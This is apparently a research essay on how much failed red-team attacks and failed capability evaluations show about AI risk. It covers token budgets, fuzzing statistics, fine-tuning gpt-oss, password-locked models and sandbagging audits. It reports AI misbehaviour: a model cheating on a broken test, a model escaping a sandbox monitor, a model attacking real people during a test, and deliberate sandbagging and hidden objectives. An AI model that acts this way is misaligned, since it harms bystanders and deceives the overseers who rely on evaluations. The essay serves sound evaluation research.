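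Finding these attacks took a month and a large crowd, and the prizes came to less than $3 per successful attack, not counting the participants' time. Anyone who obtained a copy could then use them with little effort or skill, so a tester who assumes that each attacker starts from nothing will underestimate what an attacker with a small budget can do.

### Attackers that need more tokens

When the attacker is an AI agent, the main limit is often how many tokens it may use. AISI tests agents on simulated company networks with weaknesses and no active defenders. One of these, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to *More compute, more capability*, no model AISI tested completed this network with a budget below 30 million tokens. A thousand failed attempts with budgets of 10 million tokens each would therefore have been almost no evidence about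 what the same agents could do with 100 million.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a new version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, given a larger budget of up to 100 million tokens, completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It also completed Cooling Tower, a second network that no earlier model had completed, in three of ten. AISI thought performance would probably keep improving beyond 100 million tokens.

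Shorter tasks show the same effect more gradually. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. About 8% of the tasks were solved at 50 million tokens but not at 10 million. As an illustration, AISI suggests that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. If that rise of about 5.4 points per doubling continued, the model would reach 55% at 1.25 billion tokens.

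These budgets are inexpensive. A run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Costs add up for evaluators because they need to run many tasks several times each, but an attacker may need to succeed only once.

Extra tokens don't always help. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks. AISI reports that on a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. On several other sets, including cyber attacks and advanced mathematics, models kept improving well beyond that budget, and newer models usually gained more from large budgets. McFadyen and colleagues warn that performance can also level off because a time limit or a cap on turns stopped the agent.

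How the attacker divides the budget also matters. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a budget among several parallel attempts worked best for questions the model could answer without tools and worst for tasks where the agent has to act on a changing environment. Anyone reporting that an agent used 100 million tokens in total should therefore state whether it made one long attempt or fifty short ones.

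METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concludes that a score at one fixed level of spending isn't satisfactory if results keep improving with spending (METR, 2026). AISI now tests models at several budgets and is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether extra computing still lets a model solve harder tasks. Failures below that budget would be weak evidence.

### Pricing a failure by the unclaimed reward

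Budgets of different kinds can be compared in money. Schechter's *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* proposes measuring security by the *cost to break*, the lowest expected cost of finding and exploiting a flaw. A company could offer a reward for a flaw and raise it until someone claims it. An unclaimed reward of $15,000 suggests that nobody who knew about it expected to find a flaw for less.

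How long testers try should depend on their expected reward, which is the prize multiplied by their chance of winning it. A skilled tester who values her time at $100 an hour and thinks she has a 10% chance of winning $15,000 should spend no more than 15 hours trying. If everyone reasons like this, the reward may go unclaimed even though an attacker could find a flaw in 500 hours, at a cost of $50,000. Criminals or governments might be willing to pay that. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their participants might have found stronger attacks with larger incentives.

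Microsoft's $50,000 prize for breaking a small version of SIKE went unclaimed until researchers found a way to do it in minutes. The reward reflected how hard it seemed to discover an attack. Once the attack was public, nobody had to discover it again, and breaking that version cost almost nothing. An unclaimed reward can therefore be used to estimate the cost of an attack only until someone publishes a method.

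A claimed reward is easier to interpret than an unclaimed one. The $20,000 prize in Anthropic's public challenge, along with whatever satisfaction the winners got from the work, was enough to attract a successful attack within a week.

Testers can also use what they spent on failed attempts to estimate a minimum price for a successful attack. If n independent attempts cost the same and all fail, the rule of three puts the chance of success per attempt below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. The average cost of a success is the cost of one attempt divided by that chance, so it is at least about a third of the total spent. After $300,000 of failed attempts, a tester can be 95% confident that a success costs more than about $100,000 on average with the same method. This estimate is based on effort actually made, whereas a reward may attract none.

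### Estimating the chance that the next test finds a flaw

Software testers have a similar problem. In *fuzzing*, a program generates huge numbers of inputs and feeds them to another program to see whether it crashes. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) describes a meeting with a security company whose fuzzer helped certify medical devices. The certification rules didn't say how much fuzzing was enough, so individual researchers decided when to stop, mostly from experience.

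Böhme proposes estimating the *residual risk*, the chance that the next input will reveal a bug when none has so far. The method comes from ecology. If biologists catch 1,000 insects and many species appear only once, the next insect may well belong to a new species. If they have caught every species many times, it probably won't. For software, a "species" can be any distinct behaviour, such as reaching a particular part of the code. The *Good-Turing estimate* of the chance that the next input does something new is

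(number of behaviours seen exactly once) / (number of inputs tested).

If a million inputs reveal 50 behaviours that occurred only once, the estimated chance that the next input reveals a new behaviour is 50 in a million, or 1 in 20,000. *STADS* (2018), in which Böhme developed the method, shows that this is also an upper bound on the residual risk, because a bug revealed for the first time is also a new behaviour. The rule of three would give a smaller upper bound, 3 in a million, but it doesn't account for whether the tests are still reaching new parts of the program.

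The estimate covers only bugs that the fuzzer can trigger and recognise. If a phone app fails only when the battery is low, a fuzzer that can't simulate a low battery won't find the bug, however many inputs it tries. Böhme limits the assurance to attackers who have similar or fewer resources and a fuzzer that is no more efficient.

It also assumes that inputs keep coming from the same distribution, but many fuzzers learn which inputs look promising and try more like them. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that the standard estimates are much too low for such fuzzers, because the chance of finding a particular bug rises during the test. An engineer who relied on these estimates might stop a campaign that needed to run orders of magnitude longer. Human red-teamers also learn as they go, so the estimates would probably be too low for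 them too.

For fuzzers that don't learn, the estimate can be much too high. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an example in which the 100th input takes a rare path through about 1,000 new parts of the code. The Good-Turing figure jumps to 1,021/100, or 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that reached something unique, rather than the parts reached, and with three such inputs their estimate is 3%. In their experiments, a tester using the older estimate to decide when to stop would waste seven times as much time.

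### How far a failure reaches

A failed attack supports a claim only about attackers with up to the tested budget, unless the tester can justify extrapolating to larger ones. Even within the tested budget, the claim needs enough independent trials. To extrapolate, the tester should have results at several budgets and should have checked that smaller tests correctly predict the results of larger ones. Hughes and colleagues did this for a tenfold increase in attempts, which gives little support for forecasting the results of a thousandfold increase.

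Real defenders can ban an account long before it makes 10,000 attempts, so a developer can reasonably include a limit on attempts in the threat model. The safety claim then depends on that limit, and someone should test whether attackers can get around it by using many accounts or practising on a similar model.

Another objection is that the rule is too weak, because the budget an attack requires changes over time. AISI notes that as token prices fall, more people will be able to afford attacks that are now too expensive. Published attacks and more capable agents also reduce the expertise an attacker needs. A claim that a system resists attackers with $10,000 should therefore include a date and the assumed prices.

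Expertise is the hardest part of the budget to extrapolate. Doubling the number of attempts has a predictable effect if the method stays the same, but nobody can similarly predict the effect of adding a person with a new idea. SIKE's reviewers could have spent ten times as long on familiar methods without finding the attack that broke it.

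## When does failing to draw out a dangerous capability show that a model lacks it?

Someone testing an AI model for a dangerous capability depends on the model to perform the task. An evaluator with plenty of time and money may still fail because they worded the prompt badly, left out a tool the model needed or gave it too little training on that kind of task. The model may also refuse or sandbag (deliberately underperform). In all these cases, someone else might later draw out the capability.

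The test can also be broken. AISI once misconfigured a hacking test so that nobody could solve it. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert. A model that followed the rules would have scored zero, however skilled it was.

Refusals can hide much of what a model can do. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of gpt-oss, an OpenAI model that anyone can download and modify. On a test of written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the ordinary version scored about zero because it refused to answer. After the researchers trained it to stop refusing and to do better at biology, it outscored human experts.

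When a model refuses in only some runs, the result can still depend on whether testers count those refusals as failures. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技, reports on AISI's tests of whether models can escape a simulated sandbox without alerting a monitor. A pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards switched off, refused in 64% of all its runs. In the least protected sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in 45% of the runs where it made an attempt. If refusals were equally common in that sandbox, counting them as failures would reduce the figure to about 16%. The higher figure is the right one for judging what the model can do.

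### From plain prompting to fine-tuning

Evaluators can remove these obstacles one at a time. The table shows what they learn if the model still fails after each step, assuming they have also taken the earlier steps.

| What the evaluator does | What a failure helps to rule out | What could still explain the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Asks plainly | That anyone can get the capability just by asking | A poor prompt, a refusal or almost anything else |
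| Improves the prompt, for instance with solved examples | That the wording was at fault | A refusal or missing tools |
| Trains the model to stop refusing | That the model could do the task but openly declined | Missing tools or sandbagging |
| Adds tools, and software that helps the model plan and act over many steps | That the model knew enough but couldn't act on it | Poorly chosen tools or too few attempts |
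| Allows more attempts or longer reasoning | That the model succeeds only slowly or occasionally | A budget that is still too small, or lack of practice |
| Fine-tunes the model on similar tasks | That the model only lacked practice | Too little training data, or sandbagging that survives the training |

The early steps can make a large difference with little extra computing. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques that improve a model after its main training. They measured each one by its *compute-equivalent gain*, which is how many times as much computing the main training would have needed for the same improvement. Most had a gain of more than 5 on the tasks they were designed for, and some more than 20.

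One example is Toolformer, a small model that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of mathematics and factual knowledge, although GPT-3's training had used about 20 times as much computing. Teaching Toolformer to use the tools took about 0.1% as much computing as its original training. An evaluator who tested the model without tools would have badly underestimated what it could do.

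Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 million for the computing used to train GPT-4, and 1% of that is $500,000, so far more people could afford to improve such a model than to build one. Their figures are rough because they come from other researchers' experiments, and a gain on one kind of task often doesn't carry over to others. Developers now build many of these techniques into their models from the start, but new ones can still appear after an evaluator has finished testing.

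In its guidance on elicitation, first published in 2024, METR asks evaluators to separate real failures from spurious ones, meaning those that a modest amount of further work could fix. A failure caused by a refusal or a badly formatted command is usually spurious.

Fine-tuning is the strongest of these methods, but one form of it, *reinforcement learning*, works only if the model sometimes succeeds. The evaluator lets the model attempt tasks and rewards its successes, which makes similar behaviour more likely. A model that never succeeds gets no rewards, and it scores zero whether it lacks the ability or sandbags on every attempt. The evaluator can instead train the model to imitate correct solutions, if someone can supply them.

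Training on solutions may teach the model something it couldn't do before, so the evaluator may have created a capability rather than found one. This distinction rarely matters for a safety claim. If attackers could afford the same training, the claim has to cover what the model can do afterwards. But success after training that only the developer could afford doesn't refute a claim about ordinary criminals.

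### OpenAI's worst-case version of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to build the most dangerous version of it that an attacker could. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, relevant training data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could improve an existing model but not build a similar one from scratch. They fine-tuned gpt-oss with the reinforcement learning system OpenAI uses for its reasoning models.

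For biology, they rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist questions. In early tests, it was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so they had o3, another OpenAI model, insert errors into published procedures and trained gpt-oss to spot them.

The trained model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. In tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" risk level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach this level even after fine-tuning.

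For hacking, the researchers trained the model on 264 puzzles from security competitions and tested it on harder ones written for professionals. Its score rose slightly, which could be due to chance, and stayed below o3's. They also tried imitation training and letting the model choose among several possible next steps, but neither added more than four percentage points. They extended the curve of successes to estimate that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them.

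The biology result is better evidence of inability than the hacking result. The training raised several biology scores substantially, so it could evidently draw out hidden ability, yet the model still fell short of experts at correcting laboratory procedures after practising that skill. The hacking scores barely changed, which could mean that the model had little hidden ability or that the training suited the task badly.

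The model's failures at hacking make the second explanation hard to dismiss. It wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools and gave up too soon on promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues think these were general weaknesses, which the model's extensive earlier training had a chance to correct. But several look like failures that METR would call spurious, and better supporting software might have fixed some of them. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their software was simple, and that other researchers have improved results by letting a model hand parts of a task to copies of itself.

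The models also attempted five simulated networks, and every model scored zero unless it received hints. This is some evidence that all of them were far from being able to carry out a whole attack. It can't show that gpt-oss was weaker than o3, because a test that every model fails can't rank them.

OpenAI bases its conclusion about biology on comparing the fine-tuned gpt-oss with an o3 that it had not fine-tuned in this way. This comparison is cautious because it gives gpt-oss an advantage, and gpt-oss still does no better overall. But if OpenAI underestimated o3, it may have underestimated gpt-oss too.

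### A network that one model never broke and its successors always did

The AI Security Institute's (AISI's) hardest test of hacking ability is Zero Energy, a simulated company network. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped build it and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design. AISI's earlier networks contained a deliberately planted way in, but this one didn't. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network every time they completed a run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

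| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Never succeeded | Never succeeded |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 (an unrelated fault ended a twelfth run) | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and nobody was watching the network or responding to the intrusion. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though it didn't give them login credentials. These conditions make it less certain that the Astra models could break into a real company, but they make GPT-5.6 Sol's failure more informative because it failed even with this help.

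Other conditions make that failure less informative. The models had no internet access, which a real attacker would have. The network was smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so there were fewer ways in, although there was also less to explore. AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Even 12 independent failures would show, with 95% confidence, only that a model succeeds less than about 22% of the time. At that rate, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

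A model that can't break into AISI's best-defended network may still be able to break into a badly defended one, and many real organisations have weak defences. To show that a model can't cause harm by hacking, an evaluator needs it to fail at something easy. Hard tests like Zero Energy are more useful for measuring what the strongest models can do.

OpenAI had similarly reported that the GPT-5.6 models could find vulnerabilities but couldn't carry out whole attacks on hardened targets without human help. AISI's result supports this claim for GPT-5.6 Sol but would have been a poor guide to the next model's abilities. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, and by mid-November AISI had seen GPT-6.2 Astra succeed in all 12 attempts. AISI had expected the network to remain difficult for much longer.

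Such a sudden change happens partly because breaking into a network requires many steps in a row. If a task has 30 steps and a model has an 80% chance of completing each one, it finishes the task about once in 800 attempts. At 99% per step, it finishes 74% of the time. An evaluator who records only whether the model finished would see nothing but failures from the first model and mostly successes from the second. Recording how many steps each model completed would give an earlier warning.

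Even a test of the same model can mislead if someone applies the result to a different target. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an outside evaluation in which the model found and exploited serious vulnerabilities but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. On AISI's hardened network, the same model succeeded in every completed run. The targets differed, and a setup error in AISI's test gave the model a head start, so the two results are compatible. But anyone who had concluded from Irregular's result that GPT-6 Astra couldn't attack hardened networks would have been wrong.

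Making a test safer can also make it weaker. The AI Security Institute (AISI) used to give models internet access in some hacking tests because real attackers have it. During one such test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest tests and then tightened its control of internet access. That seems reasonable, but when a model fails without internet access, evaluators should ask whether it would have succeeded with it.

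### Models that suspect a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. According to the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend, so its evidence that a model is well behaved is a failure to find misbehaviour. The 96% figure doesn't show that the model was sure it was being tested, or that its suspicion changed its behaviour.

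A clean run is weaker evidence the more often the model behaves better because it suspects a test. Suppose a badly behaved model would reveal itself in 90% of runs if it never suspected a test, and a well-behaved model never triggers a false alarm. One clean run would then lower the probability that the model is badly behaved from 50% to about 9%. If suspicion made the badly behaved model restrain itself in 43% of runs, the probability would fall only to 33%. If it did so in 96% of runs, the probability would fall only to 49%, so the clean run would provide almost no evidence.

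The 43% comes from Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2, which did not measure restraint. Investigators looked inside the model for signs that it was treating a situation as a test and letting this affect a substantive choice. They found strong signs in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little idea of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour. This is a good objection because the value of the test depends on that effect, as the calculation shows.

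Test awareness affects capability tests too, but less directly. To sandbag, a model that suspects a test also needs a reason to underperform and the ability to do so convincingly. Researchers study sandbagging by building models that deliberately hide abilities. If a model suspects a test but shows no sign of sandbagging, its failure is still some evidence that it lacks the capability, though weaker than if it had been unaware.

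Evaluators often look for such signs in a model's written reasoning, but this check is becoming less reliable. 凤凰网科技 reports AISI's finding that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for the models AISI had tested earlier was about six minutes. A model that can do this much unwritten reasoning could also deliberately underperform without writing down that it was doing so. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people oversee models are weakening, some faster than expected.

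Awareness of being tested weakens evidence of bad behaviour much less. After the July incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were only part of the evaluation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to believe nothing is real.

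### The inability argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, describes several kinds of argument a developer could make. The simplest is the *inability argument*, that a model cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting. If this is true, the developer doesn't have to show that its safeguards work or that the model is trustworthy.

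When the support comes from failed tests, the argument needs at least four premises:

1. To cause the harm, an attacker would need the model to do something that the tests measure.
2. The test tasks are no harder than that part of the real work.
3. The evaluator drew out at least as much ability as any attacker could while the claim is in force.
4. The model did not hold back.

Each premise can fail separately. Most of OpenAI's biology tests for gpt-oss used harmless tasks as stand-ins for difficult steps in making a weapon. If an attacker could get around one of those steps, for instance by hiring someone with laboratory experience, the first premise would be false for that step. The second premise is false when GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy is used to support a claim about badly defended companies. For gpt-oss, the third premise depends on whether anyone could train the model much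 better than OpenAI did. Whether a model recognizes that it is being tested is relevant to the fourth premise.

If each of the four premises has an independent 90% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is about 66%. If one were false, the model might still be harmless, but the tests would no longer be good evidence that it is.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely less on inability as models become more capable, and OpenAI's cybersecurity ratings show this happening. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" if it can, among other things, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a general goal. It had placed GPT-5.6 Sol below this level. Shortly before releasing GPT-6 Astra, it said only that it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached Critical. OpenAI had rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical by the time that model came out, and Thesis9 reports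 that the company released it with tighter safeguards and vetted people who wanted fewer restrictions. The case for releasing the model now depends on those measures, so failed attempts to get past them matter more than failed attempts to draw out the capability.

### Can a margin turn a lower bound into an upper bound?

AISI takes the common view that tests give only a lower bound on capability, and describes the Zero Energy successes as "a floor, not a ceiling" for the Astra models.

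Wallace and colleagues estimated the highest level of dangerous capability an attacker could draw out of gpt-oss. They didn't claim to have tried everything, but argued that an attacker with the assumed resources would be unlikely to get much more out of the model than they had, and that what they got was below the dangerous level. This kind of argument needs a *safety margin*, a gap between the evaluator's best result and the level at which the model would become dangerous. If later improvements are smaller than the gap, the model stays below that level.

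Davidson and colleagues proposed a similar idea, called a safety buffer. Developers would add protections at a capability level below the one they consider dangerous, to allow for improvements that nobody has made yet.

Evaluators can measure such a margin using the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose an evaluator estimates that a model would be dangerous only if its developer had used 100 times as much compute to train it. One later technique with a gain of 5 would leave the model well below the dangerous level. If gains multiply, two such techniques would give a gain of 25, still within the margin, but three would give 125 and exceed it. Davidson and colleagues found single techniques with gains above 20 and say it is unclear how much techniques improve a model when combined, so even a margin of 100 may not be enough.

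The disagreement is largely about whether anyone can predict the gain from further elicitation. If an evaluator tries several different methods and each adds little to the last, more methods would probably add little too. The extra methods that Wallace and colleagues tried on the hacking tasks are evidence of this kind. But the same team chose all of them, so a second team with different methods might still draw out more capability.

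Failed tests can't prove an upper bound on a model's capability, so the lower-bound view is strictly correct. But they can make an upper bound probable for a stated group of attackers over a limited period. The evidence is strongest when a model fails at easy parts of the dangerous task even after training that demonstrably improved it on other tasks. It is weakest when the model fails only at the final step of a long task, because a small improvement could then be enough. A developer who wants to claim an upper bound should therefore report how far the model fell short and explain why later improvements are unlikely to close the gap.

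### When a result expires

A failed test can stop being good evidence even if nobody made a mistake. The most obvious reason is that the model changes, since an updated version may perform differently under the same name. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the version of Claude Mythos Preview that completed Cooling Tower also completed The Last Ones twice as often as an older version with the same name.

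A result can also become outdated even if the model doesn't change. Someone may publish a better way to prompt or train models, or release a tool that the evaluator didn't have. The developer may let customers fine-tune a model that they could previously only query, which gives them a method the test may not have covered. Each of these changes reduces the safety margin. If improvements cut the margin by a factor of five each year, for example, a 25-fold margin would last two years. Developers can't know this rate in advance, so they should retest before they expect the margin to run out.

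The expiry of this evidence matters most for open-weight models like gpt-oss. A company can restrict or withdraw a model on its own servers if AISI or anyone else finds that it is more dangerous than the company thought, but it can't take back a model that people have downloaded. The original test of an open-weight model therefore has to support a claim about attackers who will have years to work on it, with techniques invented after the evaluator gave up.

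## How can we tell that the attacker could have succeeded?

People who report failed attacks usually guess or omit q1, the chance that the attack would have exposed a flaw if there were one. They can often measure it with a *positive control*, in which someone plants a known flaw in a system, hides it from the attacker and counts how often the attacker finds it. The records that privacy auditors plant in training data are positive controls.

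### Planting bugs in software

Programmers have used this idea since the 1970s. In *bug seeding*, which Harlan Mills of IBM proposed, one person adds known bugs to a program and others test it without knowing where those bugs are. Suppose the testers find 40 of the 50 seeded bugs, or 80%, along with 60 real bugs. If both kinds are equally hard to find, those 60 are about 80% of the real bugs. The program therefore had about 75 real bugs, and about 15 remain.

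*Mutation testing* automates the process. A tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small change, such as "less than" in place of "less than or equal to". It then runs the program's tests on every copy and counts the copies that fail at least one test. If most copies pass, the tests would miss many real bugs too.

Some changes to a program don't affect what it does. In a loop that counts up from 0 by ones, "stop at 10" and "stop at 10 or more" do the same thing, so no test can tell them apart. Counting such a change as a miss makes the tests look worse than they are. Similarly, anyone who plants a flaw in an AI model has to check that the flaw is there.

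### Eight out of ten

Suppose a red team examines ten copies of a system, each with a different planted flaw, and finds eight of the flaws. The best estimate of q1 is 80%, but with only ten trials the 95% confidence interval runs from 44% to 97%.

The team then examines the real system and finds nothing. If the team never raises false alarms and the probability of a flaw was 50% beforehand, it falls to 17% when q1 is 80%. Across the confidence interval for q1, the resulting probability could be anywhere from 2% to 36%. Finding 80 of 100 planted flaws would narrow that range to 11% to 23%.

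The team should also examine clean copies without knowing which they are. Otherwise an attacker who reports a flaw in every system would get a perfect score. If the team reported flaws in six of ten clean copies and eight of ten flawed ones, L would be 0.2/0.4, or 0.5, and its failure to find a flaw would lower the probability of one only to 33%. Clean copies matter less when the attacker has to demonstrate the flaw, such as with a working exploit, because a sound system will rarely yield one.

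### Password-locked models

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues built positive controls for elicitation in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They trained language models to perform well on a task when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. An evaluator without the password sees poor answers, as if the model lacked the ability. The researchers know the model has the ability because it performs well with the password.

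Fine-tuning on correct solutions usually unlocked the models. On tasks with long answers, such as coding and mathematics, a single solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Fine-tuning on solutions to one kind of problem often unlocked the ability to solve other kinds, even when the researchers had locked each kind with a different password.

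Other methods were less reliable. When the solutions came from a weaker model that made mistakes, the locked models often stayed far below their full ability. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's 2024 tests for dangerous abilities in Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude model. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the ability on coding tasks but did worse on mathematics, where the locked model imitated a model so poor that it rarely produced a correct answer to reward.

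The results change when the password lock is harder to break. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes a lock that trains the model's internal activity, as well as its answers, to differ when the password is missing. Hofstätter and colleagues tested a model locked this way in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). Prompting could bring out its hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning worked on a coding task. An evaluator who had measured q1 for prompting on multiple-choice questions would have badly overestimated it for coding.

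### Auditors who accuse innocent models

Deciding whether a model is hiding an ability is harder than bringing the ability out, because a model that hides nothing may also improve with training. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested both tasks at AISI. One team prepared five models, two of which hid abilities unless they received a password. The other three hid nothing, but the team gave two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to attract suspicion.

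A second team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It judged only one of the five models correctly, accusing one sandbagger and all three innocent models. It cleared the other sandbagger, Cedar, writing "we are confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". One of the innocent models was a copy of the small model the team had received as a trustworthy reference, with added layers that did nothing.

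The team then got 80 more hours and permission to train the models. It fine-tuned them on a single correct answer to a test question. Cedar's scores rose sharply, and the team correctly identified it as a sandbagger. But a model that wasn't sandbagging also improved by 10 percentage points on hard science questions, so the team continued to accuse it. The team also lost confidence in its correct accusation of the other sandbagger, Oak, which underperformed only on hacking tasks. It ran out of time to train Oak on a hacking task. The researchers later found that this would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points. Two of the team's five final verdicts were correct.

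If we took these counts at face value, an acquittal by this team would be evidence of guilt. In the second phase it accused one of two sandbaggers and two of three innocent models, which gives

L = (1 − 1/2) / (1 − 2/3) = 1.5.

Taylor and colleagues rightly decline to estimate rates from so few models. The result also depends on which innocent models the team faced. In an easier trial game, the innocent models had no misleading habits, and the team accused none of them. But the final game shows that experts can spend 240 hours on an audit and still give little reason to trust them when they judge a model innocent.

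A model that isn't sandbagging can also give answers that suggest it is. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging to five unmodified models. Three models correctly answered no to every question. Llama 3.3 70B wrongly answered yes to three questions, and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so for six.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) sets the threshold of its statistical test so that it falsely flags 10% of 171 genuine models. At that threshold, the test caught 10 of 11 runs in which a model sandbagged on targeted questions, but only 2 of 11 in which it sandbagged uniformly. Passing the test is therefore strong evidence against targeted sandbagging but almost no evidence against uniform sandbagging. A positive control that included only targeted sandbagging would not have revealed this weakness.

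### Searching for hidden objectives

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar game in 2025 with a single model, which they had trained to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers and to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) notes that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. Those three could study the model's internals and training data, whereas the fourth could only send it messages. This suggests that access matters a lot, but only one team had such limited access, so its failure could also have been bad luck. The game didn't include a model without a hidden objective, so it couldn't measure how often teams would wrongly report one.

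Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent so they could repeat the search many times. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests, in 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, and trained the models not to admit to them. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each investigation.

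When the agent used only ordinary conversation, one of its guesses was right in 35.5% of investigations. The best tool, which had a second model write many passages for the target to continue, raised this to 58%. Another tool, which pushed the target's internal activity towards honesty, lowered it to 22.3%. Targets treated this way often admitted to faults they didn't have, which misled the agent.

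If the agent never raised false alarms, a failure with the best tool would give L = 0.42 and lower the probability of a hidden behaviour from 50% to 30%. But the main results don't include a false alarm rate. The agent has to make ten guesses even about a model with no hidden behaviour, and someone using it on a real model wouldn't know which guess, if any, was right.

In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang et al., 2026), 25 human auditors examined records of research projects, some honest and some that a researcher had deliberately corrupted. If we count a judgment that sabotage was at least 54% likely as an accusation, the auditors made accusations in 51% of audits of corrupted projects and 31% of audits of honest ones.

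The table compares these tests. The last column shows how much a report of "nothing found" should change the odds of a flaw.

| Test | Planted flaws caught | Clean systems accused | L when the test finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues, before training | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 | Undefined, because no innocent model passed |
| Taylor and colleagues, with training | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 | 1.5 |
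| Shenoy and colleagues, human auditors | 51% | 31% | 0.71 |
| *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, targeted sandbagging | 10 of 11 | 10% | 0.10 |
| *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, uniform sandbagging | 2 of 11 | 10% | 0.91 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, best tool | 58% | Not reported | 0.42 or higher |

Testers can also use planted flaws to see how often similar attackers miss the same ones. The corrupted projects contained 33 planted flaws, and between three and six auditors looked at each. On average, an auditor missed a flaw completely 74% of the time. If all the flaws had been equally hard to find, about eight would have escaped everyone, but 16 did. This gives a rough estimate of the share of flaws that an attacker's methods can't find, which testers otherwise have to guess.

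A different kind of attacker can reduce that share. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 fully identified 32% of the faults, compared with 17% for the human auditors, and AI models found some faults that no human had noticed.

### Are planted flaws easier to find?

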